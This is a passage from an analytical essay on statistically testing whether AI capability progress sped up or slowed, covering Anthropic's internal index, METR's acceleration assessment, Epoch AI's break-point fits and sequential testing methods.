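Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, nine models raised Anthropic's best score, and a line fitted to their scores rises 14.0 points a year, with a scatter of 1.3 points. Opus 4.7 is 0.2 points above that line, and Fable 5, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, is 4.6 points above it, just outside a 95% interval of ± 3.9. The public data therefore also support the view that something changed, but only narrowly, because Fable 5's score is less precise than those of the other recent Claude models.

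The AECI's error bars also need caution, because they may be too small. Anthropic acknowledges that the bars for Mythos Preview are large, since most benchmarks are too easy to measure it well. But it based the bars on the spread of results from recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method produces only half the spread that a full bootstrap would. Unless Anthropic rescaled the bars, they probably show about half of the error that comes from the choice of benchmarks.

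### What the slope ratio shows

Anthropic also calculates a *slope ratio* like Epoch AI's, dividing the slope after a chosen breakpoint by the slope before it. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later period contains only two models, released 61 days apart. Over such a short period, even a small error in either score or release date can change the slope a lot.

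A single jump would produce similar ratios even if the pace had never changed. Suppose Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on a trend of 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. A line fitted to all three would rise 2.1 times as fast as the trend, and a line through the last two would rise 3.6 times as fast. A slope ratio calculated straight after an unusually good model therefore doesn't show whether the gain is a one-off or the pace has increased.

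(The earlier slopes of 15.5 and 15.7 are steeper than 13.6 probably because of a mistake that *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out. In the first version, Anthropic set the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points, which stretched the scale. The ratios are unaffected, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor.)

Anthropic accepted that its trajectory had bent upward and said it did not know whether the new trend would continue. It denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research. The people who made the main advances told the company that AI had not helped them much. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. It added that major research contributions attributed to the model in early reports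 had looked smaller on closer inspection. These arguments concern the cause of the bend and do not establish whether it was a jump or a lasting change of pace.

Anthropic uses its index mainly to rule out an acceleration, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. That inference requires enough statistical power, and with a prediction interval several points wide, an acceleration or a slowdown could go undetected for months.

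Outside readers at first leaned towards a one-time jump. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took Opus 4.7's position on the old trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was larger. He also noted that Anthropic had probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models. On this view, Anthropic had gained several points by moving to a larger class of model, and could not repeat that gain with every release.

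### Jump or faster pace: the evidence to November 2026

Later models' scores should run parallel to the old trend line if the jump was a one-off, and move further away from it if the pace has changed. Anthropic's next system cards assessed the trend mostly in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, described the model's capabilities in AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called the model's ability to speed up internal research "in line with current trends".

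Saying that a model is on or above trend means little unless the reader knows which trend is meant. On the public ECI, Fable 5 was 4.6 points above the line for Anthropic's earlier models but only 0.5 above the line for record-setting models from all companies. If the expected trend includes Mythos Preview, a model can be "on trend" because the faster pace has continued.

The most thorough outside analysis is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval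 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate is much firmer than the ratios from April because it covers a whole year after the breakpoint. But the interval reflects only the random error within one version of the analysis. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no change) to 2.9. Every version gave a ratio above 1, so none suggests that Anthropic was slowing down. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

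A ratio of 1.9 does not by itself rule out a single jump. If Anthropic's releases had been spread evenly over the year and had followed the old trend of 13.6 points a year, except for one jump of 5.8 points halfway through, the fitted slope would still have been 1.6 times the old one, which is inside METR's interval. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave a similar ratio, about 1.7, in a system card for one of its Haiku models before METR's report.

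The unreleased models provide the better evidence. Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could support a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change of pace before or after. Adding the internal models' scores raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and the points keep climbing too steeply for a single jump to explain. METR could test that explanation only because it had those scores, which an outsider plotting public releases would have lacked.

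The ratio also depends on whether the series covers one developer or all of them. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every company. METR suggested that the index may understate Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the scores just before the breakpoint are too low, the earlier slope is too shallow and the later one too steep, which inflates the ratio.

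Catching up may also explain part of the gap. When Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, it was 3.1 points behind the leader on the public ECI. By June 2026, Fable 5 held the record. Anthropic gained 12.5 points between those two models, and about a quarter of that gain made up the earlier deficit. Anthropic did improve that quickly, but the industry's frontier moved more slowly.

The exact ratio became important because Anthropic has a safety threshold at a twofold acceleration caused by AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described its research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from a private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in late September, still reported no sustained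 twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The data are too imprecise to show which position is right. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not distinguish 1.97 from 2, and whether the threshold is met also depends on how much of the change AI caused. METR tentatively guessed about 80%. With that share, a ratio of 1.9 implies an acceleration from AI of about 1.7, which is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval implies 2.4. METR based its wider judgement partly on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can examine the index but not the findings that METR considered most informative.

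## Testing for a change in the rate of progress

The rate of progress can change gradually even while several releases in a row each fall within their prediction intervals. To check for this, an analyst can test whether a line that changes slope partway through fits the data better than a straight line. Epoch AI used this method to identify the speed-up it announced in December 2025. The same calculation can test for a slowdown, which would appear as a decrease in slope.

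### A line with one bend

The usual model is

*y* = *a* + *b* *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

*y* is the score of a model released at date *t*, and *τ* is the *breakpoint*, the date at which the slope changes. The last term is zero before *τ*, so the slope is *b* before the breakpoint and *b* + *c* after it. If *b* is 14 points a year and *c* is −7, the rate of progress halves at *τ*. The two segments meet at *τ*, so the line has no jump there.

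When *τ* is unknown, the computer tries many dates. For each one it finds the *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise the sum of squared errors, and it keeps the date with the smallest sum. It has to fit both segments together. Epoch AI at first fitted them separately and then shifted the second to meet the first, so the second segment matched the data less closely than it could have. Correcting this moved the breakpoint by one day and changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year.

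The search leaves out dates near either end, where a segment would contain only one or two models. Epoch AI searched between the 10th and 90th percentiles of its dates. Stata's manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a widely used break test, repeats the advice to cut 15% from each end when the analyst has no better information. With 17 models, this cuts two or three at each end, so the search can't find a slowdown that began with the last two releases.

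### The price of choosing the date from the data

For a date fixed in advance, an ordinary *F-test* compares the two fits:

*F* = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) / ( RSS₂ / (*n* − 3) )

RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the straight line, and RSS₂ is the same sum for the bent line. For Epoch AI's 17 scores they are 237 and 138, so *F* is 10.0. If someone had chosen 8 April 2024 as the date of the bend before seeing the data, the p-value would be 0.007.

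The standard test assumes that the date of the bend was chosen in advance, but the search picked it because the bend fits best there, and in any noisy series some date will look like a bend. More fundamentally, the standard theory fails because the date of the bend, *τ*, has no true value to estimate if the slope never changes, as *Robust bent line regression* (2016) notes. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2022) works through the simpler case of a change in the average. The test statistic for one fixed date follows a chi-squared distribution, but the largest statistic over all dates does not, even with unlimited data. The paper's simulated false alarms also cluster near the two ends of the series, which is another reason to leave the ends out of the search.

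The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all candidate dates, but he had no threshold for judging whether it was significant. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, supplied the large-sample theory for a wide class of models, so many economists call the method the Quandt–Andrews test. Its standard tables of critical values don't suit capability data well because they assume a long series and explanatory variables without a trend, whereas here the explanatory variable is time. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the tables also work poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the amount of scatter changes over time.

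Davies's method puts an upper limit on the p-value instead. In its simplest, one-sided form,

*p* ≤ Φ(−*M*) + *V* × e^(−*M*²/2) / √(8π)

*M* is the largest test statistic, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution at any single date, and Φ(−*M*) is the p-value it would have if its date had been fixed in advance. The second term corrects for searching over many dates. *V* is the total size of the statistic's rises and falls as the candidate date moves across the range. If the statistic hardly changes, testing many dates is much like testing one, so the correction is small.

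*Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the method to linear models whose scatter has to be estimated from the data. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, this version works even for small samples and is slightly conservative, because the p-value it gives is an upper bound. Physicists use the same idea. In *Seminars and Conference Papers*, Davies quotes a paper on the Higgs boson in which a signal of 5.9 standard errors at one mass fell to about 5.1 after the physicists allowed for having searched a range of masses. With that correction, the probability of getting such a signal by chance is roughly 90 times higher.

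A two-sided bound of this kind raises the p-value for Epoch AI's 17 dates from 0.007 to about 0.04. The value of *F* needed for significance at the 5% level rises from 4.6 to about 9.4, just below the observed 10.0.

Analysts who don't trust a formula can simulate the null hypothesis. They fit a straight line, generate thousands of artificial series around it with the same release dates and scatter as the real data, run the whole search on each, and count how often the largest *F* exceeds the one from the real data. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz recommend simulation, which they say is often the simplest method. In their example, the thresholds from large-sample theory were about twice as high as they should have been.

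Simulation can also reproduce features of the data that formulas leave out. If the series contains only record-setters, the analyst can simulate every release and keep only the records. If some periods are noisier than others, the analyst can use the wild bootstrap that O'Reilly and Whelan propose. It keeps each error at its own date and randomly changes only its size or sign, so the simulated data are noisy in the same periods as the real data.

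### Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 and tried 5,000 breakpoints on the record-setting models. The results, with the slope and squared errors of the straight line recalculated from the published scores, were:

| | One line | Two segments |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (points a year) | 10.9 | 8.3, then 15.5 |
| Sum of squared errors | 237 | 138 |
| Fitted parameters | 2 | 4 |
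| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bent line was bound to have the smaller errors, because a straight line is just a bent line with *c* = 0. AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, charge for the extra flexibility. With *k* fitted parameters,

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, and BIC approximates how strongly the data support one model over another. Lower is better on both. Each extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and ln *n* to BIC, which is 2.83 for 17 points. The bent line's two extra parameters add 4 to its AIC and 5.7 to its BIC, but its better fit lowers the first term of both by 9.2. Its AIC is therefore 5.2 lower than the straight line's, and its BIC is 3.5 lower.

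Halving the gap in AIC or BIC and taking the exponential converts it to a ratio. Epoch AI reports an evidence ratio of 13.5 from AIC and a Bayes factor of 5.7 from BIC. A Bayes factor multiplies a reader's starting odds. Someone who initially thought a straight line four times as likely as a bend would end up with odds of 5.7 to 4 for the bend, or a probability of 59%.

The evidence ratio of 13.5 is too high for so short a series. AIC has a standard small-sample correction, which adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *k* includes the size of the scatter as a parameter. It adds 1.8 for the straight line and 5.5 for the bent one, which lowers the evidence ratio to about 2. Neither criterion fully accounts for the search for the breakpoint, since both treat the breakpoint as an ordinary parameter.

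Epoch AI also resampled its 17 frontier points 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC in 90% of the resamples and the better BIC in about 80%. These percentages are not the probability that the bend is real. A resample of 17 points contains only about 11 different AI models on average, and treating the duplicates as independent data when calculating AIC and BIC favours the bent line because it is the more complicated fit. Interpreting the percentages fairly requires knowing how often the bent line would win if the true trend were straight, which Epoch AI doesn't report.

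A separate bootstrap of all the models gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the breakpoint. It resampled the models but kept each model's score fixed, so these intervals leave out the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the score of Gopher, the first model in the series, is 82 to 110, and the one for Megatron-Turing NLG is 94 to 127. Epoch AI warns readers about the width of these score intervals. The bootstrap also assumes that the trend has exactly one bend and no jump, and Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

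The weakest part of the analysis is the estimate of 8.3 points a year for the slow period. It is based on only the six of the 17 models that came out before the breakpoint, and it averages a rapid rise with a period of almost no progress. The first four models came out within 14 weeks, during which the record rose by almost 15 points. A year later, GPT-4 added 7 points, and in the year after that, Claude 3 Opus added less than 1.

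Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 would not substantially change its conclusions. This is right about the existence of a bend, for which the evidence gets much stronger. With the same breakpoint and only the 13 models from GPT-4 on, *F* rises from 10 to about 35 because the four noisiest scores are gone. But the earlier slope falls to 2.7 points a year and the later one rises to 16.2, so the speed-up becomes sixfold instead of twofold, far outside the published interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The data show fairly clearly that progress was faster after spring 2024 than in the year after GPT-4, but they give little indication of how much faster it was than earlier progress in general.

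Estimates of a change also tend to be too large when the test barely detects it. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated a change in the average that their test detected about half the time, and the detected changes looked 62% too large. When the test detected nearly all of the changes, the overestimate was only 6–7%. This happens partly because samples are more likely to pass the test when noise exaggerates the change, and partly because the search picks the date at which the change looks largest.

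Later scores are a better check than any reanalysis of the same 17. The straight line, extended to mid-September 2026, predicts a record of about 160, and the bent line predicts about 167. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the record at that time was 166, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI updated the index in between, but the changes were far smaller than the gap between the two predictions.

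### A steeper slope or a jump

A bent line can't represent a sudden jump, so it treats one as a steeper slope. Separating the two takes one more term:

*y* = *a* + *b* *t* + *d* × (1 if *t* ≥ *τ*, otherwise 0) + *c* × max(0, *t* − *τ*)

Now *d* is the size of the jump and *c* is still the change in slope. If *c* = 0, the jump moves capability ahead once without changing the rate of progress.

Epoch AI's later work fits separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models, so both the level and the rate of progress can differ between the two groups. Its April 2026 study found that this split gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models had a one-off lead and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

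In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted two lines, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. That lead of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

These two lines explain how reasoning models could have caused the change in the December analysis, even though its interval for the breakpoint ended on 19 August 2024, before any reasoning model existed. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024. A bent line fitted to data with a jump in September has to start climbing months earlier to reach the higher level in time, so one would expect the estimated breakpoint to come before the jump.

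How much the slope changed is less certain, because the slower line depends heavily on GPT-4. GPT-4 scored very high for its release date, and because it is the first point in the series, it flattens the line. The nine later non-reasoning records, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, rise by 10.8 points a year with very little scatter. Reasoning models improved about a third faster than those nine, compared with more than twice as fast when GPT-4 is included. Without GPT-4, the slopes still differ by 3.4 points a year, or about four standard errors if the scatter around each line is independent. The jump barely changes, at 4.9 points.

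GPT-4 was the frontier model of its day, so there is no good reason to exclude it. But without it the result falls from "more than double" to "a third faster", and anyone quoting the result should say so. Epoch AI also counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the slower series ends there and can't show how non-reasoning models would have progressed afterward.

### What changed in METR's trend

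METR noticed in its first paper on time horizons that models from 2024 on were improving faster than earlier ones. People have since disagreed about when the speed-up began and what caused it. Epoch AI fitted a bent line to METR's horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models were released. Other fits to METR's data date the speed-up to February or March of that year, well before those models.

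Training on human ratings of answers is an unlikely cause of the faster trend, because OpenAI's InstructGPT already used it in January 2022. Reasoning is the main candidate. The main objection is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does not reason at length before answering, already seemed to be on the faster trend in June 2024. In the METR figures that Epoch AI tabulates, the longest horizon grew from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes between March and November 2023, and then to 18.7 minutes by June 2024. The second increase was larger (a factor of 2.2 compared with 1.6) and took slightly less time.

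That is suggestive, but the 95% interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 9 to 34 minutes, so growth may not have sped up before the autumn. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could reconcile the two views, since companies may have used it on coding before they released models that reason at length. Outsiders don't know when each company started using it.

Epoch AI calls its own split imperfect for a similar reason. Over the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models produce reasoning text, and spending more computing power on each answer. A break test can date a change to within about a year at best, and all three shifts fall inside that window.

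### Several breaks, running totals and probabilities

The bent line assumes one break. The Bai–Perron method finds the best dates for one break, two breaks and so on, and tests whether each additional break improves the fit enough. PELT (pruned exact linear time) chooses the breaks that minimise the squared errors plus a fixed penalty for each break. It runs quickly because it discards dates that can't be part of the best solution.

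PELT's speed is no advantage on a series of 17 points, since it matters only for series with thousands. With so few points, the number of breaks PELT finds depends on the penalty, and there are too few data to show whether the penalty was right. Bai–Perron is workable for at most two breaks. Each additional bend adds two parameters, and with two bends a segment has about six models. A fit with two bends would probably look good on Epoch AI's series (fast in early 2022, slow until 2024, then fast again), but the first segment would rest on four scores with intervals of 18 points or more. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) reports examples in which several slope changes gave a reasonable fit although no individual change seemed to need an explanation.

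Cumulative sums, or CUSUM, look for small departures that keep going the same way. In the version that Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe, the statistic for a possible change after the first *τ* of *n* values is

*C* = √( *τ*(*n* − *τ*)/*n* ) × | average before − average after |

To use this on a trend, the analyst replaces the scores with their distances from the line. A simpler version fixes the trend from older models and adds up the distances of the new ones. Suppose four releases in a row fall 1, 2, 2 and 3 points short. With a scatter of 1.2 points, none but the last would look unusual on its own. Together they are 8 points short, and chance would typically produce a total of about 2.4. (The real margin is smaller. If the fitted trend is too steep, every release falls short for the same reason, and the analyst has to simulate that error as well.)

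A Bayesian changepoint model gives a probability for each possible date. It starts with a prior belief about the date and multiplies it by how well a bend there explains the data. With vague priors on everything else, this is roughly

P(*τ* given the data) ∝ P(*τ*) × RSS(*τ*)^(−(*n* − 3)/2)

where RSS(*τ*) is the sum of squared errors for the best line that bends at *τ*. Applied to Epoch AI's 17 scores, with all dates in the search range equally likely beforehand, it puts about 70% of the probability in 2024, nearly a quarter before 2024 and about 5% after. There is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the bend came after the first reasoning models. "8 April 2024" sounds much more precise than that. But these probabilities assume that there was exactly one bend and no jump. Whether there was a bend at all is a separate question, with its own prior.

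A Bayesian model can also include the uncertainty of each score, so that Gopher, whose score is less certain, counts for less than GPT-5. This became easier in November 2026, when the ECI itself moved to a Bayesian model with better-founded error estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both of Epoch AI's break analyses used the older version of the ECI.

For a series of about 20 models, the choice comes down to this:

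| Method | With about 20 points |
|---|---|
| One bend, simulated threshold | Works, and estimates the change in slope |
| Bayesian model with one bend | Works, and is best for the date; the priors matter |
| Cumulative sum | Works for checking new releases against an older trend |
| Bai–Perron | Two breaks at most, as exploration |
| PELT | Little use |

### Testing for a slowdown

Suppose a sceptic suspected in August 2025 that GPT-5 marked the start of a slowdown. The ordinary test is valid here because the date comes from an event rather than from a search through the scores. A trend line fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models, with its slope allowed to change on 7 August 2025, rises by 12.6 points a year before GPT-5 and 15.7 after it, up to June 2026. The estimated change is +3.0 points a year, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to +8.3.

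The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't reject an unchanged trend. The interval also excludes many of the slowdowns the sceptic feared. Halving the earlier rate, for example, would mean a change of −6.3, far below the lower end.

Without a date in mind, the sceptic would have to search for one, which raises the *F* needed for significance. The best-fitting bend in these 13 scores is upward and falls in October or November 2025. Its *F* of about 4 is well short of significant after a search. Software for Davies's test can also be set to test only for decreases, which makes a slowdown easier to detect. This is legitimate if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the data. An analyst who first tested for a speed-up, found none and then tested for a slowdown has run two tests and needs to correct for both.

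A jump can mislead this test too, by making a steady pace look like a slowdown. If one unusually large model lifts the series by several points and the following releases only keep the old pace, a bent line may climb steeply to that model and then flatten. Adding the jump term *d* guards against this, but three or four models after the break provide little information for estimating *c*.

A bend test that uses only record-setting models also leaves out releases that fall short of the record. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored about 2 points below Epoch AI's reasoning trend in July 2026, but the test would have given the same result in August as in June because neither set a record. GPT-6 Astra then scored almost exactly on the trend line in September.

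Economists have long used the same tests to check whether productivity growth has changed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed the methods by applying them to American manufacturing. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* found mixed evidence of a slowdown in Canada after 1990, and the result varied considerably from year to year as statisticians revised old figures and added new ones. ECI scores are also revised, because every new benchmark result can shift the scores of older models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 at the start of September 2026 to 162 two weeks later. That revision is almost half the size of the model's July shortfall, so an analyst who reports a slowdown should keep a copy of the data and repeat the test on each new version of the index.

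## False alarms, missed slowdowns and the time detection takes

A test run soon after progress slows will usually miss the change, because the first few records still lie close to the old trend. An analyst can work out in advance how long detection will probably take, and how many extra false alarms would result from trying to detect a slowdown sooner.

### How long a halving takes to show

Suppose records on the ECI have been rising by 15 points a year and the rate falls to 7.5. Developers set four records a year, and scores scatter around the trend by 2 points. Suppose for now that the analyst knows the exact old trend line and the date of the change.

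If the new line starts where the old one stopped, a record set *t* years after the change falls short of the old line by 7.5 × *t* points on average. That is 1.9 points after three months, 3.8 after six and 5.6 after nine. The standard error of the estimated change in slope is

σ / √( Σ *t*² )

where σ is the scatter and the sum covers the records since the change. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the true change has to be 2.8 standard errors, as in a comparison of two scores. After two records the standard error is 3.6 points a year, so a change of 7.5 is only 2.1 standard errors. The third record lowers the standard error to 2.1, and the change is then 3.5 standard errors. The test therefore reaches 80% power with the third record, nine months after the slowdown began.

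With *r* records a year over *T* years, the sum is close to *rT*³/3. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ( 3 × 2.8² × σ² / (*r* × Δ²) )^(1/3)

where Δ is the change in slope. For the example, *T* is 0.75 years, or 9 months.

Detection takes longer if the trend lines before and after the slowdown need not meet. The level may have jumped at the same time as the slowdown, so the analyst can't use the distance of the new records from the old line to estimate the new slope, and must estimate it from the new records alone. The 3 in the formula becomes 12, which multiplies the detection time by 1.59 and gives about 14 months. In practice, the analyst has to wait for the fifth record.

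| Change to the example | Months if the lines meet | Months if they need not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 14 |
| Scatter of 1 point | 6 | 9 |
| Scatter of 4 points | 14 | 23 |
| Two records a year | 11 | 18 |
| Twelve records a year | 6 | 10 |
| Progress stops completely | 6 | 9 |
| Progress slows by only a quarter | 14 | 23 |

Halving the scatter shortens detection time as much as quadrupling the number of records. But better tests can remove only part of the scatter, because some of it comes from real differences between models.

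Nobody knows the old line exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from *L* months of earlier records, and the lines meet, the detection time *T* becomes

1/*T* = 1/*T*₀ − 1/*L*

where *T*₀ is the time with a known line. Two years of earlier records raise the 9 months to 14, and three years raise it to 12. With nine months of earlier records or less, the test never reaches 80% power, however long the analyst waits, because the error in the old slope alone is too large.

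Detection takes longer when the date of the break is unknown, because searching for it raises the threshold for significance. For Epoch AI's 17 models, the threshold rose from 2.1 to 3.1 standard errors. A similar increase here lengthens the wait from 9 months to almost 11. If the old trend line is also estimated from two years of records, the wait is about 20 months.

A slowdown is easier to detect among Epoch AI's record-setting reasoning models, which have a scatter of 1.2 points and set about seven records a year. With those values, two years of earlier data and no known date for the slowdown, it would take about nine months to detect a halving in the rate of progress. The test would still miss one halving in five at that point.

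### The Rosetta Stone simulations

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their method, the basis of the ECI, would reveal a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose true capability rose linearly until a chosen date and then more steeply, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. Their example used 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and excluded scores below 5% or above 95%.

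They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and calculated the slope ratio. They counted the speed-up as detected if the ratio exceeded a threshold, a rule that uses no standard error or p-value.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. That is much faster than the nine months above, mainly because the simulation had about 60 models a year instead of four. For the example settings, the formula gives 2.4 months if every model counts, but only frontier models counted in the simulation, so a test with a 5% false positive rate would have taken longer.

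Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. This is close to the formula's factor of 4, since an eightfold increase in scatter multiplies the time by 8^(2/3). Detection was also 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

The size of the speed-up hardly affected how long detection took, which surprised Ho and colleagues. An eightfold speed-up changes the slope seven times as much as a doubling does, so a test should detect it in about a quarter of the time. One possible explanation is that the slope ratio is so noisy in the first months that it often crosses the threshold by chance, whatever the true change.

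When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. At the average false positive rate, an alarm raises that probability to only 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation, not as proof.

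On real data from 2023 onwards, the method found a bend in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. The detection threshold was 2, so the method narrowly missed the speed-up. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7.

### Speed against false alarms

The first slope estimates after a change are mostly noise. In the example with four records a year, an impatient analyst might report a slowdown whenever the estimated new slope is below 11.25 points a year, halfway between the old rate of 15 and the halved rate of 7.5. The table compares this rule with a standard test, again assuming that the date of the change and the old trend line are known.

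| Records since the change | False alarms, impatient rule | Halvings detected, impatient rule | Halvings detected, 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3 months) | 32% | 68% | 15% |
| 2 (6 months) | 15% | 85% | 55% |
| 3 (9 months) | 4% | 96% | 94% |

After one record, the impatient rule catches two thirds of real halvings, but it also reports a slowdown in a third of the cases where nothing has changed. The standard test limits false alarms to 5% and so misses most halvings at that stage. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because a single record contains too little information. By the third record, both rules work well.

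The simulations of speed-ups apply only partly to slowdowns. If progress starts at 15 points a year, doubling it changes the slope by 15 points a year, while halving it changes the slope by 7.5. The halving therefore takes 1.59 times as long to detect.

A slowdown also reduces the number of data points in a series that includes only record scores. If scores rise by 15 points a year and there are four releases a year, each release is on average 3.75 points better than the last. If the scatter of 2 points is independent from one release to the next, a new release beats the previous one 91% of the time. After the rate of progress halves, this falls to 75%. The series leaves out releases with low scores, which would have been the best evidence of the slowdown. The remaining scores are too high by about 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 before the slowdown. After a speed-up, records become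 more frequent, so the test has more data.

An analyst can test for a slowdown using the length of the wait for a new record. If records arrive at random at an average rate of four a year, the chance of waiting more than nine months for the next one is e^(−3), or 5%. But this applies only to a single wait chosen in advance. In a series with twelve waits, the chance that at least one exceeds nine months is 46%, so a gap that long is weak evidence of a slowdown if it was picked for being the longest.

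### Checking after every release

People test for a slowdown again after each major release, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. If an analyst tests an average at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. With ten batches it is 19%, and an analyst who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually report a change that never happened.

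The problem is somewhat worse for the slope of a trend, because the latest records have the most weight and successive tests overlap less. Five checks then produce a false alarm between 14% and 23% of the time. Five unrelated tests would produce one 23% of the time.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. The simplest version uses the same stricter threshold at every check. With five checks on equal batches, each has to reach a p-value of about 0.016 instead of 0.05, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. In the example, this lengthens the detection time from 9 months to about 10. Another version starts very strict and relaxes later, so the first of five checks requires a difference of 4.6 standard errors and the last only 2.04. This suits capability data because the early checks have little chance of detecting a slowdown.

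Both versions require the analyst to plan the number of checks. A *likelihood ratio* avoids this. It measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the scores than another, here "progress halved on this date" against "the trend continues". Each new record adds

( *e* × *s* − *e*²/2 ) / σ²

to the logarithm of the ratio, where *s* is the record's actual shortfall from the old line and *e* is the shortfall expected after a halving. Suppose that records at three, six and nine months fall short by 2, 3 and 6 points. The ratio is 1.6 after the first record, 5 after the second and more than 400 after the third.

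If the trend has not changed, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks. In this example, the analyst could report a slowdown after nine months. The 5% limit holds only if the analyst specified the date and size of the slowdown beforehand. When the date is uncertain, the analyst can list several possible dates in advance and average their ratios.

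Ho and colleagues suggest that sequential methods might reduce their false positives, but did not try any. Correcting for the number of checks would not be enough, because their rule, a threshold on the slope ratio, has no fixed false positive rate even for a single check.

### Choosing the start date afterwards

An analyst can also run many tests without noticing, by looking at the chart first and then choosing where the slowdown began. The flat year on the ECI after GPT-4 looks much less flat if the period starts one record earlier. Between that earlier record and Claude 3 Opus, the top score rose by more than 7 points in about two years. An analyst who can choose among five start dates and four benchmarks has 20 possible comparisons, even if the published chart shows only one.

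Climate scientists have studied this problem more thoroughly than anyone in AI, because of a long dispute about whether global warming paused after 1998. That year was exceptionally warm because of a strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2013* (2013), a report by the United Nations' climate panel, gave these trends for four 15-year periods:

| First year | Warming per decade (°C) | 90% interval |
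|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| 1996 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| 1997 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 1998 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

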